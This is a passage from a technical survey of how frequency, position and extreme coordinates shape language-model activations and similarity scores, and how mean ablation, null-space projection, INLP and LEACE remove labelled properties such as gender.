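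Kaneko and Bollegala argued for keeping the top components. They proved that a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it, has the smallest error when it keeps the directions with the largest variance. The proof concerns reconstruction, so it doesn't settle which directions represent meaning, but their experiments are more relevant. On MEN, a word-similarity test, unmodified GloVe embeddings scored 67.7, compared with 69.5 after All-but-the-Top and 73.0 after a linear autoencoder as wide as its input. Good results therefore don't require deleting the top components. However, the autoencoder may have shrunk the dominant directions, since the proof allows it to rescale directions in its hidden layer.

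Liu, Ungar and Sedoc shrink the main directions instead of removing them. They multiply each component by $\alpha^{-2}/(\sigma_i + \alpha^{-2})$, where $\sigma_i$ is the component's variance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Components with high variance shrink the most, but none disappears. This responds to an earlier objection that removing components entirely either leaves too much noise or discards too much information. The method improved the original vectors' scores by up to 18.86% on SimLex-999, another similarity test. However, they still treat high variance as a sign of irrelevance.

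Word frequency is useful for some tasks. Kaneko and Bollegala give the example of a search engine, which needs to distinguish words like "the" from words that indicate a document's topic. Frequency also helps with next-token prediction, which is why Liu, Arora and colleagues call the frequency gradient "a feature, not a bug". To test this, they rescaled the frequency component in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while the model solved school mathematics problems. Keeping 65% of the component reduced the error rate from 12.3% to about 10.5%, a relative reduction of 14.3%. Amplifying the component made the model worse, as did changes of the same size along a random direction.

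The model therefore uses this direction, perhaps a little too much on these problems. The evidence that other models would also benefit from reducing it is weaker. All nine models in one test improved at their best setting, but only two of the gains were statistically significant, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes some improvement likely.

The first principal component of a language model's activations may not represent word frequency. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this component holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token position reduced the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Deleting the first component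 in such a layer would mostly remove these extreme values, and any frequency direction in the later components would remain.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, measured where concepts lie relative to the high-variance directions. They took 27 concepts, such as male and female or country and capital, and computed the average difference between the final-layer activations of paired words. They then compared each concept vector $v$ with the main directions $u_i$ of the unembedding matrix, in decreasing order of variance. The share of $v$ along $u_i$ is

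$$E_i = \frac{(v \cdot u_i)^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

They added up these shares, starting from the direction with the most variance, until they reached half of the total. On average over 17 models, the directions counted by that point accounted for 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random vectors. Concept vectors therefore tend to lie in low-variance directions, which suggests that a researcher could delete the top directions without losing much of these concepts.

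The tendency was absent in two Llama models, where concept vectors lay no further into the low-variance directions than random vectors, and reversed in OLMoE. Subtracting paired words also cancels what they share, which could itself produce the pattern. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with SAE features and linear probes, and used a second score that is negative when a vector lies mostly in low-variance directions. Random vectors also score negative, because they spread evenly over all directions while the variance does not. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185 and random vectors −0.175, so the probe result for that model is weak evidence for the tendency.

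Acharya and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the rows of the unembedding matrix. When they subtracted the rows for paired words, instead of the words' activations, the concept differences lay mainly in the high-variance directions. Deleting this matrix's top components as nuisances would remove part of the information that separates "king" from "queen".

The high-variance directions also encode grammar. In six of eight models, a probe identified a word's part of speech more accurately from the tenth of directions with the highest variance than from the tenth with the lowest. The differences were small (62.8% against 57.6% in Llama-3.2-3B), and a probe with access to every direction reached 78% to 86%. Grammar is a nuisance when studying meaning, but a model needs it to write well, so it makes sense to check what a high-variance direction encodes before deciding whether to delete it.

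### When frequency obscures a gender direction

In one case from research on gender bias in word vectors, removing a dominant direction helped to isolate another property. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that in GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most common words tend to score as male and rarer words as female, so a bias score may partly measure frequency.

Hard Debias estimates a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and removes it from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Double-Hard Debias* that word frequency distorts this estimate. They retrained GloVe on a corpus in which sentences containing "boy" appeared twice as often. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender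 difference vectors also changed. The contexts of "boy" had stayed the same, so its frequency is the likely cause.

To address this, they removed one principal component before applying Hard Debias. They tested the top components one at a time, each time sorting 500 male-leaning and 500 female-leaning words into two clusters, and chose the component whose removal made the clusters match gender least. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

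With GloVe, the clusters matched gender 100% of the time before debiasing, 62.1% after Hard Debias and 55.5% after the double method (chance is 50%). The double method had used the same kind of score to select which direction to remove, so a different test is more convincing. Wang and colleagues trained a system to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and compared its scores on sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. On the harder type of sentence, the gap was 29.0 points with the original vectors, 19.7 with Hard Debias and 7.7 with the double method. The gap was 10.4 points with a version of Hard Debias that treats every word, including gendered ones, so some of the improvement may come from treating more words.

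It is also less certain that the removed component encoded frequency. Wang and colleagues chose it for its effect on debiasing, and in word2vec it was the eighth component, well outside the three that Mu and Viswanath removed. The procedure also lowered accuracy at sorting the Battig words into categories from 51.2% to 46.7%.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested removing more components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. They computed the principal components from the differences between male and female words, not from the whole vocabulary. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, and the first ten explained over 93%. Removing the first brought direct bias, the average size of neutral words' projections onto the gender direction, close to zero. This result is nearly guaranteed if the gender direction is that component.

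Associations between words proved harder to remove. Kresin and colleagues measured them with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how similar two groups of words are to male and female terms. The score rose and fell irregularly as they removed more components, and no single component had a strong effect on it. Words also kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours. The vectors moved further from their starting points, but this is unavoidable because removing another perpendicular component can only increase the distance.

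### Frequency and agreement between models

Mean subtraction also makes different models' representations look more similar. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 30 sets of vectors from text and image models. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Subtracting each model's mean and rescaling the vectors to length 1 increased this overlap for every pair of models.

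They then tested how word frequency affects the overlap between language models and text-embedding models, networks designed to turn text into vectors for comparison. They ranked English words from common to rare and measured the overlap in groups of 500. The overlap was higher for common words and fell roughly linearly as $f^{-1/2}$ increased, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The trend remained when they used only words that are a single token in every model, and when they used only one part of speech.

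Bangachev and colleagues interpret this as noise. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and training data contains fewer examples of rare words. The nearly perpendicular vectors of the rarest invented words in the 2015 experiments fit this explanation. If it is correct, projecting out a frequency direction cannot correct the vectors of rare words, because their errors do not lie along one shared direction.

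Frequency could also increase the overlap directly. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the first word in the most common group is about 500 times as frequent as the last. The ratio is only about 1.1 between ranks 5,001 and 5,500. The most common words would therefore have similar neighbours in any two models that both encode frequency, even if their representations had little else in common, and neither control rules this out. Measuring the overlap again after removing a fitted frequency direction from both models would help separate the two explanations.

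## How do position and a few extreme coordinates dominate similarity scores?

A word has the same length and frequency wherever it appears, but its position changes from one text to the next. Language models need information about position to track word order, so they encode it in their activations. This affects any comparison between tokens from different places. Two unrelated words may have similar activations because both come near the start of a prompt, and two uses of the same word may have different activations because they are 400 tokens apart.

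### Splitting an activation into position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated position from everything else by averaging. They write the activation of the token at position $t$ in text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations at that layer. The position mean is the average activation at position $t$ over all $C$ texts, minus $\mu$. The context mean is the average over all $T$ positions of one text, minus $\mu$:

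$$\text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu.$$

The remainder, $\text{resid}_{c,t}$, is whatever these terms do not account for, such as information about the particular token.

Subtracting $\text{pos}_t$ from every activation at position $t$ removes the average effect of position. Take two texts of two tokens each and a single coordinate, so that $\mu = 5.5$:

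| Token | Activation | Position mean | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, first | 2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Text A, second | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Text B, first | 4 | −2.5 | 6.5 |
| Text B, second | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Before the subtraction, every token's nearest neighbour comes from the other text. Afterwards, it comes from the same text.

The method removes only the average effect of position. If position affects nouns and verbs differently, the difference stays in the remainder, which Song and Zhong describe as not negligible. The subtraction can also remove too much. If every prompt follows one template and the same word is always at position 12, $\text{pos}_{12}$ includes the effect of that word. Computing the averages therefore requires texts whose content varies freely at each position.

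### The size and shape of the position part

Song and Zhong's main measurements use 6,400 texts per model. They left out each text's first token because it receives so much attention that it distorts the plots.

They do not report the share of variance that position explains. Instead, they report a relative norm, $\|P\|_{\text{op}} / \|M\|_{\text{op}}$, where $M$ contains the activations minus $\mu$ and $P$ contains the matching position means. The operator norm is a matrix's size along its strongest direction. The square of the ratio therefore compares the variance of the position means along their main direction with the variance of the activations along theirs. These are the averages over layers on web text:

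| Model | How it receives position | Relative norm | Cosine between position and context means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vector added to the embedding | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned vector added to the embedding | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | adjustment to attention, based on distance | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | rotation of the vectors that attention compares | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, the ratio is still 0.974 at layer 8 (0.95 when squared), but it falls to 0.075 in the last layer. In most of the Llama 2 layers that Song and Zhong list, it is about 0.15 (about 0.02 when squared), so position is a much smaller part of the activations there.

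The mean vectors for each position lie close to a subspace of roughly 9 to 13 dimensions and form a smooth curve, often a spiral, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the pattern of similarities between positions. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, also produced the curve on random tokens, so the curve does not depend on which text usually appears at each position.

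Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly orthogonal, which would let a researcher remove one without damaging the other. Their results support this for GPT-2 and BERT. For Llama 2, the average cosine is 0.19, above their random baseline of 0.1, and it reaches 0.32 on Wikipedia text. Llama 2's early position means also lie almost entirely along one direction, which is unexpected if they form a spiral. A few extreme values at certain positions could explain this.

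Llama 2 and many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which encodes how far apart two tokens are but not where either one is in the text. Absolute position still enters in other ways. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces part of it to the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, while the hundredth divides its attention among a hundred tokens. In image models with rotary encoding, *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that absolute position comes from the edge of the image and that particular heads rebuild it in later layers.

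Deleting one position direction is unlikely to remove all of the effect of position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that projecting out the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B reduced the effect of absolute position by only 3%. Zeroing 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%, though this is a much larger intervention. Subtracting the mean activation at each position covers every direction in which the average activation changes with position.

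### Cosine similarity, coordinate by coordinate

Position can also affect similarity through a handful of individual coordinates. Earlier work had found that the activations of randomly chosen tokens in language models have high cosine similarity, a property called anisotropy. The usual explanation was that all the activations lie in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested this by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate. The contribution of coordinate $i$ to the similarity of $u$ and $v$ is

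$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and the contributions of all the coordinates add up to the cosine. Averaging $CC_i$ over random pairs of tokens and dividing by the average cosine gives the coordinate's share of anisotropy. If the whole space were responsible, each of 768 coordinates would supply about 0.13%.

They used 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 500,000 random pairs to compare four early models with 768 coordinates each (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) against two sets of word vectors. The last column of the table comes from a second test, explained below.

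| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the largest coordinate | Variance explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 30.8% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

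Timkey and van Schijndel call coordinates like these rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460, compared with 32,400 for the rogue one. Two tokens with the value 180 in that coordinate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, whatever their other coordinates contained.

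A coordinate can contribute a large share of the average cosine without doing harm. If it had the same value in every token, it would raise all the similarities by a similar amount and mostly preserve their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test to see whether rogue dimensions also determine which pairs are more similar than others. They deleted the coordinate with the largest contribution, recalculated the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the proportion of variance in the original scores that the remaining coordinates explain.

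In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate largely determined the similarity score, and the other 767 explained only 4.6% of the score's variance. GPT-2 has several of these rogue dimensions. In its last layer, the remaining coordinates explained 82% of the variance ($r^2 = 0.82$) after one rogue dimension was deleted, but only 23% after three were deleted. In the earliest layers, deleting a coordinate usually made little difference.

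Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In GPT-2's layer 9, distances without the three highest-variance coordinates explained 0.2% of the variance in the original distances. In BERT's layer 11, the $r^2$ was 0.43, so removing the coordinates affected distance less than it affected cosine similarity. The distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine results to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

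### What the rogue dimensions encode

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer. The extreme values came mainly from the first token of the input, full stops, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two first tokens was above 0.99. Between tokens elsewhere, it was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. Single words fed to the model one at a time would therefore all appear nearly identical if the model added no start marker.

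A similarity measure dominated by one coordinate would still be reasonable if the model also relied mainly on that coordinate. One study tested this by setting each coordinate in the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measuring the change in the model's predictions as KL divergence, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and the dominant coordinates often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, though not in proportion to their effect on similarity.

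This test may underestimate the importance of rogue dimensions. Models regularly normalise activations, rescaling all the coordinates by a common factor that depends on their overall size. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by changing the parameters that apply after this rescaling, when the rogue dimension had already influenced the scale of all the others. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites other work from 2021 in which removing outlier dimensions from BERT did damage the model.

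### Standardising each coordinate

Their remedy is to standardise the activations. For each coordinate, subtract its mean over a reference corpus and divide by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardization gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, so none can dominate by scale alone. Unlike whitening, it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place.

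Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarity with human ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Each word's vector was an average over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. They plot the gains but don't give the numbers in the text.

The alternatives to standardisation were less reliable. Subtracting only the mean failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. Removing the top seven principal components, as Mu and Viswanath had proposed for word vectors, failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped in all layers, though often less than standardisation.

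After standardisation, the later layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies had found that these models represented word meaning less well in their later layers, and Timkey and van Schijndel attribute most of this apparent decline to rogue dimensions. Their result is better evidence that the structure was already there than Li and colleagues' LDA experiment, because standardisation uses no information about which words are similar. However, the result applies to averages over hundreds of sentences, and averaging had already reduced the effects of position and context.

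### Massive activations and attention sinks

More recent work links the extreme coordinates to how models distribute attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, much of the weight goes to an uninformative token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that the first position receives 40% of all attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, 49% in Qwen-3 and 65% in two Llama 3 models.

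The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied occur at these same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) summarises several years of research finding that these activations stay in fixed coordinates, hardly vary with the input and work like a constant bias. They are also more pronounced in larger models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly in one layer and keep the same direction in later ones.

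A constant can be essential to a model without carrying information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* cites work showing that performance collapses when the weights linked to massive activations are disturbed. GPT-Neo, an open model with 43% of its variance in one coordinate, also seems fragile. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of its attention heads with their averages to find out which heads help it continue repeated text. Replacing even randomly chosen heads from the same layers destroyed 97% of that ability. It is therefore safer to correct for an extreme coordinate when calculating similarity than to delete it from the running model.

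Extreme coordinates are still common. Adler and colleagues found 10 coordinates in GPT-2, 25 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 in Qwen-3-14B that exceeded 15 times the median size in at least one layer. These make up about 1% or less of each model's coordinates.

The share of the variance held by a few extreme coordinates depends on the model and the sample. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. Delisle and Tan found that including the first token can make the variance far more concentrated.

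Anisotropy also remains in Gemma-2, though it may be weaker than in GPT-2. Adler and colleagues averaged the activations of each common token and measured how far these averages lay from their overall mean. In the last layer of GPT-2, the distance was 0.30 times the length of the overall mean, and in Gemma-2 it was 0.66 times. If the deviations are perpendicular to the mean and to each other, the averages for two tokens have a cosine of roughly $1/(1+0.30^2) \approx 0.92$ in GPT-2 and $1/(1+0.66^2) \approx 0.70$ in Gemma-2. Adler and colleagues subtract the mean before calculating any similarity.

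### Does standardisation still work?

Standardisation can help, but the choice of reference tokens matters more when the extreme values occur at only a few positions. Suppose that a coordinate has the value 1,000 at the first token of each 512-token text, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere else. Its standard deviation over all the tokens is about 44. After standardisation, its standard deviation among ordinary tokens is only 1/44, compared with 1 for every other coordinate, so any information it holds about those tokens has almost no effect on the similarity score. The first token still has an extreme value of about 23.

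Leaving out the first token before calculating the mean and standard deviation avoids both problems. Other sink tokens, such as some full stops, may also need to be left out. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* instead caps values in the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean.

Adler and colleagues tested another correction, which replaces each extreme coordinate with its corpus average. They applied it when predicting how each token's average activation changes from layer to layer. At the final layer, the correction raised the cosine between the predicted and actual values from 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, from 0.70 to 0.82 in Gemma-2 and from 0.72 to 0.82 in Qwen-3. In the two Llama models, the cosine fell slightly because their errors had another cause. These results suggest that extreme coordinates are often a nuisance in current models,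 but that correcting them doesn't always help.

Another option is to change the similarity measure and leave the activations alone. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* found that, on text-embedding models with crowded vectors, cosine performed worse than some measures based on ranks or absolute differences, which limit the influence of a few large coordinates. Neither this study nor Adler and colleagues' used a current language model's activations to repeat the 2021 comparison with human word ratings.

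### When the model uses position

A model can need position to predict text, even though position is a nuisance in a study of word meaning. Adler and colleagues traced one such use in GPT-2 small, identifying five attention heads, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, whose output for a given token depends almost entirely on its position. Position accounted for 90% to 99% of the variance.

Three of these heads attend mostly to the start marker at the beginning of the text. The marker's vector is always the same, but the attention weight on it varies smoothly with the current token's position. In one head, position predicted this weight with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Multiplying the fixed vector by this weight produces a signal that also varies with position, so in these heads the attention sink helps encode position in addition to absorbing spare attention.

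GPT-2 already has position vectors in its embedding, but the heads write position mostly into other directions. Only 0.2% to 19% of the variance in their position signal lies in the subspace of the original vectors.

To test whether later layers use the new signal, Adler and colleagues removed a 20-dimensional subspace from the outputs of the five heads and left the original position vectors in place. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, rose by 0.0117 nats. This was 38 times the increase from removing the same subspace from layer-1 heads that do not write position into it (0.0003), and about 11 times the increase from removing a random subspace of the same size (0.0011).

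Both controls are fairly weak. The other heads put little into the position subspace, so there was little to remove. A random set of 20 dimensions out of 768 would normally hold under 3% of the variance in the heads' output, whereas the position subspace held 88%. The experiment shows that GPT-2 uses this information, but not that it matters more than other information of the same size. The total effect of 0.0117 nats is also small, lowering the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.2%.

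Loss rose most on tokens where position would plausibly help, by 0.028 on tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 on tokens that begin a word. It rose by only 0.002 on punctuation and fell slightly on tokens that continue a word. Adler and colleagues found no similar group of heads in the early layers of Gemma-2, which uses RoPE, so the result may not apply to current models in this form.

Gemma 2 does encode position in other ways. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. For each feature, they correlated the activations' component along the feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, using 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Some features had a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value with one of these distances. Features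 that track position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occurred throughout the network.

These features are unlikely to be an accident of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues deleted the subspace of the dense features at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned far fewer dense features. Deleting the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. However, the test covered dense features of every kind, not just those that track position. The position results are also correlations, so they show that Gemma 2 encodes these distances but not that it uses them.

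A model may also turn position into something closer to document structure. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained a small six-layer model that reserves 48 numbers in each activation for position and 720 for meaning. In deeper layers, the position part grouped tokens by sentence. Two principal components captured 94.1% of the variance in the model's learned position vectors, compared with 23.4% in an ordinary version. The separated model also did better on 42 of 65 linguistic properties in probing tests, although it was slightly larger than the models it was compared with.

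In Lequeu and colleagues' experiments, a model with RoPE kept only weak traces of document structure, while Gemma 2, which also uses RoPE, has features that track sentences and paragraphs. The results possibly differ because the models in those experiments can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so they lack the causal mask that gives Gemma 2 information about position. Gemma 2's much larger size may also contribute.

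Song and Zhong's subtraction removes very little of the effect of a token's place in its sentence. Their position means depend on a token's distance from the start of the text, but sentences begin at different distances in different texts. Two tokens can therefore still look similar after the subtraction because both come just after a full stop. Removing this effect would require a second set of means, based on the distance from the last full stop.

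## How do mean ablation and null-space projection remove a labelled property?

Song and Zhong could subtract a mean for each position because every token's position is known. With gender or part of speech, researchers often have labels for only some examples, so they need an edit they can fit on those examples and then apply to any activation. They usually find one or more directions that carry the property and remove the activation's component along them.

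### Deleting one direction

For a unit direction $v$, null-space projection sets the component of an activation $x$ to zero:

$$x_{\text{null}} = x - v\,(v \cdot x).$$

Mean ablation replaces the component with its average over reference data. If $\mu$ is the mean activation in those data,

$$x_{\text{mean}} = x - v\,\big(v \cdot (x-\mu)\big).$$

The two results differ by $v\,(v\cdot\mu)$, which is the same vector for every activation, so the two methods give the same distances between activations but can give different cosines. Let $v$ be the second of two axes, with a mean of 10 along it, and take the points $(3, 9)$ and $(-1, 11)$. Null-space projection gives $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and mean ablation gives $(3,10)$ and $(-1,10)$. The distance is 4 in both cases. The cosine is −1 after projection and 0.92 after mean ablation, because mean ablation gives both points the same large second coordinate.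 Subtracting the overall mean before calculating cosines removes the discrepancy. A linear probe trained after the edit can absorb the shift into its constant term.

The choice between the mean and zero matters more in a running network, because its later layers learned from activations whose component along $v$ was usually near the mean and may never have been zero. Normalisation makes zeroing more disruptive. In the last layer of XLNet, one rogue dimension accounts for almost all of an activation's length. If the next step rescaled every activation to a fixed length, zeroing that coordinate would make the others about 8.5 times larger, while setting it to its mean would barely affect them.

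Mean ablation also changes the representation less. The average squared change is the variance of $v \cdot x$ for mean ablation, and that variance plus $(v\cdot\mu)^2$ for null-space projection. However, the result of mean ablation depends on the reference data used to compute the mean. An average over Wikipedia may be an unusual value for chat prompts.

Neither formula specifies how to choose $v$. Steering methods, which change a model's output by editing its activations, commonly use the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) describes null-space projection along this difference as the standard way to erase a concept.

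### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier choose the directions. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works as follows for a label with two values:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Delete the component of every activation along $w$, by multiplying with $I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}$.
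3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove $n$ dimensions. With more than two classes, the classifier has several weight vectors, and each round removes all the directions they span.

The researchers first removed gender from GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. Thirty-five rounds of null-space projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so much of the gender information remained in a form that a linear classifier could not detect. Removing learned directions worked better than removing hand-picked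 ones. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten differences such as "woman" minus "man".

Null-space projection can take many rounds. To remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers and projected out one of the 768 dimensions for each. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

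A classifier's weights $w$ are often the wrong direction to delete, which helps explain why null-space projection needs so many rounds. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Unless $w$ is parallel to $\delta$, deleting $w$ leaves part of $\delta$ in place, so the averages still differ and the next classifier can use the difference. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) proves a version of this for linear regression. The first round deletes the best regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, although deleting $X^\top y$ alone would have been enough.

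Deleting $\delta$ itself makes the two averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this with 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. But INLP did better on one measure of biased word associations and improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity.

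### LEACE and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a label linearly guarded if no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. They prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof fits in a line. Let a classifier compute $b + Wx$, and let the loss $\mathcal{L}$ be convex in that output, as cross-entropy is. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the outputs within each class cannot increase the loss, so

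$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+Wx,\,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid z],\,z)\big].$$

If all the class means equal $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant prediction $b+W\mu$. Conversely, suppose a constant is the best prediction under cross-entropy. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to $W$ is zero at $W=0$, so the class means are equal.

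Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of the activation and every label. If $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the matrix of these covariances, an edit $x \mapsto Px+b$ guards the label exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{xz}=0$. Many matrices $P$ satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

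Here $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The edit whitens the activation, isolates the part correlated with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Like mean ablation, the edit preserves the mean, because the formula uses $x-\mu$.

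For a label with two values, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xx}$ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}, \qquad w = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\,\delta.$$

Mean ablation measures a component along $v$ and subtracts it along the same $v$. LEACE measures along $w$, the direction linear discriminant analysis (LDA) would choose to separate the two classes, and subtracts along $\delta$. A projection is oblique when these two directions differ. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that ordinary deletion of the mean difference is the same as LEACE if the data have mean zero and are white. Activations with rogue dimensions are far from meeting these conditions.

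An example by Belrose and colleagues shows why the oblique projection changes the data less. Let $a$ and $z$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be $(a,\,a+z)$. Only the second coordinate depends on $z$. An orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to keep the $a$ in the second, so it returns $(a, a)$ and the average squared change is only 1.

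Oblique projections can lengthen a vector, as when $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$ in this example. In early experiments with several layers, the activations of some models grew until the calculation failed. The researchers fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection whenever the edit increased the total variance.

The theorem also helps with properties that have many values. With $k$ classes, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ dimensions. It also accepts numerical labels such as token length, but then it only prevents linear regression from predicting the number. If the embedding arranges lengths in a circle, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, treating each length as its own class is safer. With 14 lengths, this would remove at most 13 dimensions and make all 14 class averages equal.

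When every example has a known label, an even smaller edit is to subtract from each activation the difference between its class's mean and the overall mean. Song and Zhong used this subtraction with position as the label.

### Results for gender and part of speech

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the last layer of BERT with the same kind of biographies. LEACE removed one dimension and was the only method they tried that reduced linear prediction of gender to chance with a small edit. INLP did not reach chance even after removing 100 dimensions. After LEACE, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, taken as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

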